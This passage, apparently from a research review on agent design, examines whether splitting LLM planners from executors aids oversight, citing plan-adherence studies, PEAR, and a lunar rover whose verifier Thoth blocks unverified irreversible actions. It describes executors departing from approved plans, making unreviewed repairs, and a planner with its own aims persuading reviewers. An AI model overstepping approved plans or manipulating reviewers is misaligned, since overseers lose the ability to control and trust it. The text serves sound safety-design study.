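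With the ReAct executor, DeepSeek-V4 carried out the declared steps in order in only 27% of ALFWorld runs and 25% of SWE-bench runs. On ALFWorld, it never did so when the plan had more than seven steps, though few plans were that long. These figures are rough because a program judged whether each run followed the plan, and it agreed only modestly with human annotators, who agreed no better with each other. Even so, if someone had approved these plans, the executor would often have done something they hadn't approved.

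The study also gives some idea of what revising a plan is worth. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed 56% of tasks with the predefined executor and 63% with the sequential one. On SWE-bench, revising the plan helped DeepSeek-V4 slightly but hurt the other two models:

| SWE-bench Verified | Predefined | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 37% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 30% | 24% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 25% | 17% |

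An executor that never changes its plan can therefore be more useful than one that changes it badly.

### Replanning on live websites

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) measured planning, execution and replanning separately on 104 tasks, such as finding the opening hours of the nearest branch of a shop. An agent wrote a list of subgoals and tried to achieve each one by clicking, typing and following links. If it kept failing at a subgoal, it could replan once, either by continuing from the last subgoal it had achieved or by starting over.

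With the small model gpt-5-nano, replanning made the plans less like those people had written for the same tasks. In ordinary-language plans, the share of steps that matched a human step fell from 71% to 65%. In plans in a formal planning notation, the share of human steps that were missing rose from 2% to 15%. Yet the agents completed substantially more tasks after replanning. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that an agent makes more workable plans once it has explored the site. Some of the gain may also come from having a second attempt.

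These repairs may therefore depend more on knowledge of the site, which an agent can pick up while failing, than on skill at comparing options. This fits step 2 of the argument better than step 3.

The researchers also gave three models the human plans to carry out, so that planning ability could not affect the result.

| Model | Own plan steps that matched a human step | Tasks completed with human plans |
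|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 71% | 36% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 84% | 29% |
| gemini-flash-2.5 | 78% | 17% |

The model whose plans least resembled the human ones was the best at carrying out human plans. Gemini, the worst at execution, gained very little from replanning. This is weak evidence that replanning depends on execution, because there were just three models, but it suggests that a good initial plan does not guarantee a good recovery. gpt-5-nano judged all the results, including its own, though its final verdicts agreed with the researchers' in 43 of the 50 cases they checked.

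### Strong planners with weaker executors

If executors had to plan as well as their planners, replacing an executor with a weaker model should reduce performance about as much as replacing the planner with one. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 84 office, banking and travel tasks. The planner could look at the accounts, calendars and so on, but only the executor could change anything. After the executor reported back, the planner could look again and replan.

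A weak planner hurt task completion more than a weak executor did. With GPT-5 as the planner and the much smaller GPT-5-nano as the executor, the system completed about 72% of the tasks. With GPT-5-nano as the planner, it completed fewer than 60%, even when the stronger GPT-5-mini was the executor. But a weak executor could still hurt performance, and the system completed only about half the tasks when Gemini 2.5 Pro planned for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

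Dong and colleagues then allowed more rounds of planning and varied which of the two systems could remember earlier steps in the task. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Planner | Executor | Both remember | Only planner remembers | Neither remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 85% | 87% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano | 87% | 86% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | 82% | 81% | 66% |
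| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 81% | 85% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 58% | 27% |

Removing the executor's memory made little difference for the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. An executor that forgets each step after reporting back can't work out a long recovery by itself, so the planner must have handled most of the failures that spanned several steps. The Gemini pair did worse without the memory, though its results also varied more between runs.

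*Plan-and-Patch* includes a different kind of unequal pair, in which only the planner was trained for the tasks. Alone, the executor completed 38% of ALFWorld tasks and 48% of TextCraft tasks. With plans from the trained autoregressive planner, it completed 46% and 66%. When the planner could also repair each failed plan once, the figures rose to 61% and 72%.

These experiments show that an executor can be useful while planning less well than its planner. But in both, as in Kaer, the planner dealt with most of what went wrong. The experiments support a design in which a modest executor hands its failures back to the planner. They provide no evidence that a modest executor could fix any failure by itself, which the objection denies. The web agents failed at most tasks even with human plans, which shows that a planner also cannot make up for an executor that is bad at its basic work.

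### Other explanations for the scores

In most of the other experiments, a single model filled both roles. Its planning and repair scores can rise together because it has become better at reading instructions or has learned more about the domain. Comparing different models does not solve this, since newer and larger ones tend to be better at everything.

Most of the failures are also mild. PlanBench moves one block, and in Kaer's tests, rerunning a subtask was usually enough when an agent or tool had failed. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) notes that some robot benchmarks never require an agent to handle a failed action, and that scores depend on the available tools, what the agent can observe and how many retries it gets. An executor could do well on such tests with a few habits, like trying again.

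Slow networks and failing services can hide planning ability, so *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) scores plans without carrying them out. That is sensible for measuring planning, but executors have to cope with such interference. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) added some on purpose, for instance by making a search tool return only its top result. Agents that planned one step at a time showed no consistent advantage over agents that planned the whole task, although seeing each result before choosing the next step might have been expected to help them recover. In most cases neither kind lost much accuracy, but with Gemini 3 Flash, the step-by-step agent lost 19 percentage points on one set of questions, while the whole-task agent lost 6.5.

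Finally, a model may remember a fix instead of working it out, since many people have written about what to do when a door is locked or a web page fails to load. GPT-4's sharp drop in performance on disguised problems shows that success on familiar ones can be misleading. Newer models handle disguised planning problems much better, but PlanBench's published results for disguised names cover only plan generation, not replanning.

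### A test that would separate the explanations

A better test would keep the executor the same and vary how much new planning each repair needs. In the warehouse example, every problem would have the robot in room B with the box, unable to get through the door to C, and only the remedy would change.

| Remedy | New actions needed |
|---|---|
| Try the door again | 0 |
| Take the open detour through D | 2 |
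| Use a key that is in B | 4 |
| Use a key that is in A | 6 |
| Use a key that is in the office | 8 |

Moving the key one room further away adds two more actions. The same executor would also have to solve each problem without an approved plan, from the same starting state and with the same goal. When the key is in the office, both versions have the same ten-action solution. The only difference is that the approved plan supplies the last two actions.

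The executor would write out its solution for a program to check, so that errors in execution would not count as failures to plan. It would get one attempt and no help from a planner. Half of the problems would use random names for rooms, objects and actions. Some long repairs are simple and repetitive, so the number of new actions is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The researchers would therefore also need to vary how many plausible but useless options the robot has.

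If repair is a form of planning, the executor's repair score should fall as the number of new actions grows, and stay close to its score on the matching problems. An executor that can't plan the trip to the office from scratch should also fail to find it as a repair. If it finds the trip anyway, even with random names, repair must use something other than general planning ability, which would cast doubt on step 4 of the argument. If it succeeds only with familiar names, it is probably remembering what people do about locked doors.

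Saetti and Scala tested ordinary planning programs on plans disrupted by one, two or five random actions. Repeating the test with several language models, including some trained only to repair, would show whether good repairers are always good planners. Designers could also learn how large a repair each executor can manage. If most failures in a real warehouse can be repaired with no more than two new actions, an executor that plans poorly could fix most of them and report the rest.

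## What separate roles protect when the executor can plan

Some language models already plan about as well as the best planning programs, so a designer may end up with an executor that could have written the approved plan itself. Even if steps 1 to 4 of the argument are true of such an executor, step 5, that separating the roles then adds little safety, needs a separate argument. Whether step 5 holds depends on what the overseers rely on and what might be wrong with the executor. It might make an honest mistake, act on misleading information, or have aims that nobody meant to give it.

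### What approval leaves out

People who approve a plan approve only the actions they have read, not later repairs, which may be common. If each action has a 5% chance of failing, a plan with 20 actions has a 36% chance of running as written. The other 64% of the time, an executor that fixes every failure itself does something nobody reviewed.

In one respect, a better executor makes this worse. A robot that can't get past the locked door stops, and someone finds out, but if it thinks of using the key, it delivers the box and the overseers may never learn how. They approved both a goal and a way of reaching it, and the robot kept only the goal. They might have rejected a plan that used the key.

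So if overseers rely only on having read the plan, step 5 is correct for an executor that may repair the plan without restriction.

### The danger of searching for powerful plans

A broader objection is that the danger comes from searching for powerful plans, whichever system does it. This objection comes from debates about the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He discussed them in 2021 with Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, tried to explain the idea through a partly fictionalized conversation with John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher.

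The Wentworth character in the dialogue imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost any difficult task. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and the ranking doesn't account for them. No agent has chosen or done anything yet, but someone who asks only for a plan that works will probably get a harmful one.

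Raemon sees two problems with relying on a researcher to read the proposals and reject the harmful ones. The researcher may not be able to tell which plans are harmful, and may have to read a great many before finding a good one. Choosing between finished plans also conveys little about what people want. Picking one plan out of 100 supplies less than seven bits of information (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6), while a detailed plan contains thousands. People can convey more by explaining what is wrong with a plan and asking for a revision.

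On this view, dividing the work between two systems changes little. A planner that only solves hypothetical problems would become dangerous, with no change to its inner workings, if someone described the real world to it and connected its output to machines. An executor that searches for repairs is already connected to machines.

Ngo replied in the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* that the argument depends on the task. It clearly fails if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", and Ngo guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis. Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. The reasoning is the same in each case, so it can't show where between these tasks the danger begins.

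Another commenter suggested that tasks are safer when they are easier and more isolated from the real world. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the line should fall at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Nobody in the exchange had a measurement that could answer this. Fetching a key in a warehouse is easy, but a warehouse is less isolated from the real world than a chessboard.

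For hard tasks, the objection applies to the planner before it applies to the executor. It is mainly a reason to doubt that people can recognize a safe plan when they read one. Separate roles are no worse in this respect than a single system that plans and acts, which would run the same search and might give people nothing to read. The objection does count against letting an executor search freely for repairs when the task is hard, because nobody reads those repairs.

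### What Drexler's model relies on

Drexler's open agency model does not depend on a weak executor. He wrote that it describes roles and relationships, and that "division of labor does not imply division of competence".

The written plans, the critics, and the limits on each task's time and budget are supposed to provide the protection. The planner can't hide a plan, because other systems must act on it, and people can reject a plan it explains badly. Drexler had in mind long projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, and accepted that a single agent may be fine for narrow tasks with quick decisions, such as driving a car.

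Some of this still works when the executor can plan. Suppose the warehouse task has a budget of six actions, and the robot has used two when it reaches the locked door. The detour through D would bring the total to five, and the trip to the office for the key would bring it to twelve, so the budget allows only the detour. But the budget limits only the number of actions, so it rules out a long repair whether or not the repair is harmful. A designer could also give the same budget to a single agent that both plans and acts.

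A reader of Drexler's 2019 report asked more directly why someone couldn't connect a plan maker to a plan executor and then to the internet. One answer contrasted this with an agent trained as a whole, so that all its intelligence serves one long-term goal. The two connected parts haven't been trained toward a common goal, and what they pursue depends on what people ask the plan maker to do. People can also inspect the plan, or check it against a model of what humans approve of, before the executor acts. The same answer conceded that this doesn't clearly solve any major problem.

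The difference in training can remain even if the executor plans very well. It disappears if developers train both parts together and reward them for delivered boxes. If developers train the planner alone and reward plans that seem likely to succeed, they may get effective but harmful plans. If they instead reward plans that reviewers like, the planner may learn to persuade reviewers.

The opportunity to check a visible plan is easier to lose. It lasts only as long as the executor keeps to the plan or shows people its repairs. How much the check is worth then depends on the executor's fault:

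- **Honest mistakes.** A reviewer may notice what the executor overlooked. This works best if the two don't tend to make the same mistakes, as two copies of one model probably would.
- **Misleading information.** A reviewer with other sources may recognize it as false. A reviewer who knows only what the executor reports probably won't.
- **Aims of its own.** A reviewer can reject a repair that serves the wrong aim, but only if the executor proposes the repair before carrying it out.

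### Limiting authority without limiting ability

Approval of a plan lapses when the plan changes, but permission for a kind of action, such as unlocking doors, stays in force however often the executor rewrites the plan. The designer can therefore control what the executor may do without making it less able.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how language-model agents commonly separate ability from authority. The model only writes text. A program around it turns some of that text into actions and enforces permissions, time limits and rules about when to stop or try again. The paper names this boundary after Descartes, who separated mind from body. The boundary doesn't depend on how developers trained the model, so a model that becomes better at planning doesn't gain permissions.

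The arrangement has drawbacks. Small changes in how the program presents information can greatly change the model's behavior. A clumsy connection can also hide what a model can do, so that a minor fix later produces a large and unexpected improvement. The model's written reasons pass through the same channel as its requests, but they may not be the real basis for its choices. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also discusses systems that only advise people and leave every action to them. The risks there are that the model persuades people, gives overconfident advice, or leads them to rely on it too much.

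### A rover that must verify before it acts

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a strict boundary of this kind, tested in simulation. The rover maintains an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, plans the work and changes the plan when something fails. It may propose any action, but a program called Thoth determines which ones the rover performs.

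The ability to plan repairs is therefore all in the language model, and the authority to act is all in Thoth, which is much simpler. Thoth applies different rules to two kinds of action:

- The rover may perform a **reversible** action unless Thoth knows that one of its preconditions is false.
- The rover may perform an **irreversible** action only if Thoth knows that all of its preconditions are true.

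Only two operations count as irreversible. Removing a power module from a switched-on unit ruins the connector, and cargo handed over at its destination locks into place. Removing the module also requires permission from Earth, and Thoth treats this permission as one more precondition. So Earth approves a single action, and its decision still applies if the rest of the plan changes.

Thoth updates its knowledge only from measurements and replies from Earth. That knowledge doesn't change if the model's output describes a stand as empty or the inventory lists a spare part as working.

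Suppose the model proposes handing over some cargo, but nobody has checked that the stand is free. Thoth finds the quickest set of measurements that would settle the question, often a single look at a serial plate, which takes 5.7 seconds. The rover makes the measurement, and the handover goes ahead if the stand is free. If nothing can settle the question in time, for instance because Earth will set before a reply can arrive, Thoth stops and reports which action it has blocked.

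Huang and colleagues proved that Thoth never starts an irreversible action with a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The proof assumes that measurements are correct and that actions change only the facts they are supposed to change. Under these assumptions, everything Thoth counts as known is true, and Thoth starts an irreversible action only if all its preconditions are known.

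### How the rover performed

The researchers compared this rule with a stricter one, which verifies the preconditions of every action, and a looser one, which blocks an action only if a precondition is known to be false. The planner was an ordinary search program in simplified trials and the language model in full simulations. A hazardous action is an irreversible one that the rover starts while a precondition is false.

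| | Verify before irreversible actions | Verify before every action | Block only known problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified trials with a hazardous action | 0 of 21,000 | 0 of 21,000 | About 7% |
| Full simulations completed | 25 of 27 | 25 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Median time | 991 s | 1,098 s | 801 s |

In some of the simplified trials, the researchers tampered with every plan that contained an irreversible action, either by moving that action to the front or by removing the measurements before it. In others, every entry in the inventory was false. Thoth's rule still prevented all hazardous actions.

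In the 58 full simulations under this rule, the language model proposed 19 irreversible actions before anyone had verified their preconditions, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. Thoth withheld all 23. In 36 simulations under the looser rule, the rover went ahead with all 21 such actions, and eight were hazardous. Two of the eight happened without any interference from the researchers. Six were attempts to put cargo on an occupied stand, and each time the cargo ended up on the ground.

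In another 28,000 simplified trials, the rover needed permission to remove a module, and Earth refused about half of the requests. Thoth never released the module without permission. In all but one trial under the looser rule, the rover removed the module before Earth's reply arrived.

Thoth's rule was safer but slower. In one delivery with mixed-up records, the median time was 1,177 seconds under Thoth's rule and 412 seconds under the looser one. The rover had picked up an item before checking what it was and had to put it down again to read its plate.

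Verifying everything took longer still and prevented no further hazardous actions. It could also leave the rover stuck. The rover can read a plate only with an empty gripper, but under the strictest rule it couldn't put its load down until it had verified that a stand was free. The rule could therefore block the step the rover needed to take before it could read a plate.

The boundary let the language model deal with surprises. The rover completed 20 of 21 runs on missions with complications that nobody had written a procedure for, such as a unit that kept overheating because a shutter was closed. Two conventional systems that follow prepared procedures completed none of these missions until engineers revised the systems.

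### What the boundary covers

This is good evidence that separate roles protect against honest mistakes. The language model made 19 premature proposals during normal work, and none led to harm. The design also copes well with misleading records, because Thoth ignores them and relies on its sensors, which gave wrong values 0.7% of the time in the full simulations. In the simplified trials, hazardous actions occurred only when the error rate reached 5%, and then in 2 of 1,000 trials. Those errors were independent, though, and a fault that caused errors in several sensors at once could be worse.

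The weak point is the list of irreversible actions, because an executor can do permanent damage with actions that its designers considered harmless. Huang and colleagues count picking up an item as reversible, because the rover can normally put it back. But the rover dropped items in 10 of 196 attempts to pick them up or put them down, and it could not pick anything up from the ground. Five runs under Thoth's rule failed after an item landed on the ground.

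Thoth checks whether the preconditions that people wrote down are true, not whether an action is a good idea, much as Kaer's policy check tests a plan against the permissions its user has granted. A planner with aims of its own couldn't remove the module without permission from Earth, but it could still waste time or use permitted actions for some other purpose. The theorem holds for any planner, including a hostile one, but it guarantees only that the listed preconditions are true, and it assumes that every command to the rover goes through Thoth.

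### The locked door under three rules

We can use the warehouse robot to compare three rules. Under each rule, it plans as well as the planner and can think of the trip to the office. Suppose a worker has locked the door to C because of a chemical spill, and the robot doesn't know this.

If the robot is free to repair the plan, it fetches the key, unlocks the door and drives into the spill. Nobody has to answer questions, and the box would have arrived quickly if the door had been locked by mistake, but nothing protects against a poor decision by the robot.

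If the robot may make only listed repairs, it can try the door again or take the detour through D, but it can't take keys or unlock doors. If the detour is closed, it reports back and someone can tell it about the spill. If the detour is open, it drives into the spill by another route. Whoever wrote the list probably had a stuck door in mind, but a locked door can mean that nobody should enter. A better list would link each repair to a kind of failure, so that the robot takes the detour if the door is stuck but reports back if it is locked.

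If the robot must return to the planner for approval, it reports the locked door and waits. The planner proposes the trip to the office, and a person reviews the new plan before the robot moves. The word "unlock" may prompt the reviewer to ask why someone locked the door. If the reviewer doesn't ask and doesn't know about the spill, the robot still enters C after the delay.

The rules also differ in how they handle the executor's other possible faults. Suppose a sign on the door wrongly tells robots to use the key, or the robot has come to want boxes delivered no matter what.

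| Rule | Honest mistake | Misleading sign | Aim of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free repair | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Listed permissions | Limits harm to what the listed actions can do | The robot still may not use the key | Same limits, if something outside the robot enforces them |
| Return for approval | A reader may notice | A reader can check, if the report mentions the sign | A reader can refuse, if the robot has to wait |

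Neither restriction protects against a robot with its own aims if the robot is merely told to follow it, so a separate program has to control the lock or the robot's motors. The return rule also depends on the planner. If the planner is a copy of the same model with the same unwanted aim, it may describe the trip to the office in a way that makes approval more likely, leaving the human reader as the only remaining check.

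Reading takes time. Suppose the warehouse has 100 door failures a month. Trying again solves 60 of them, the detour solves 25, and 15 need the key. If each review takes ten minutes, the three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Reviews | Time spent on reviews | Uses of the key without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free repair | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Listed permissions | 15 | 2.5 hours | 0 |
| Return for approval | 100 | Almost 17 hours | 0 |

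If every repair needs approval, 85 of the 100 requests are for another try at the door or a familiar detour. Someone who reads so many routine requests may start to approve every request without much thought, including the 15 that matter.

A designer can combine the rules, as the lunar design does. The robot could retry stuck doors and take familiar detours on its own, but would need approval to use a key or do anything else that is hard to undo. That would keep the number of reviews near 15 and direct them to the repairs most likely to matter. Someone would still have to decide in advance which actions need approval, and the dropped items on the Moon show how easily people can get that wrong. The warehouse would also have to accept late deliveries whenever nobody was available to give approval.
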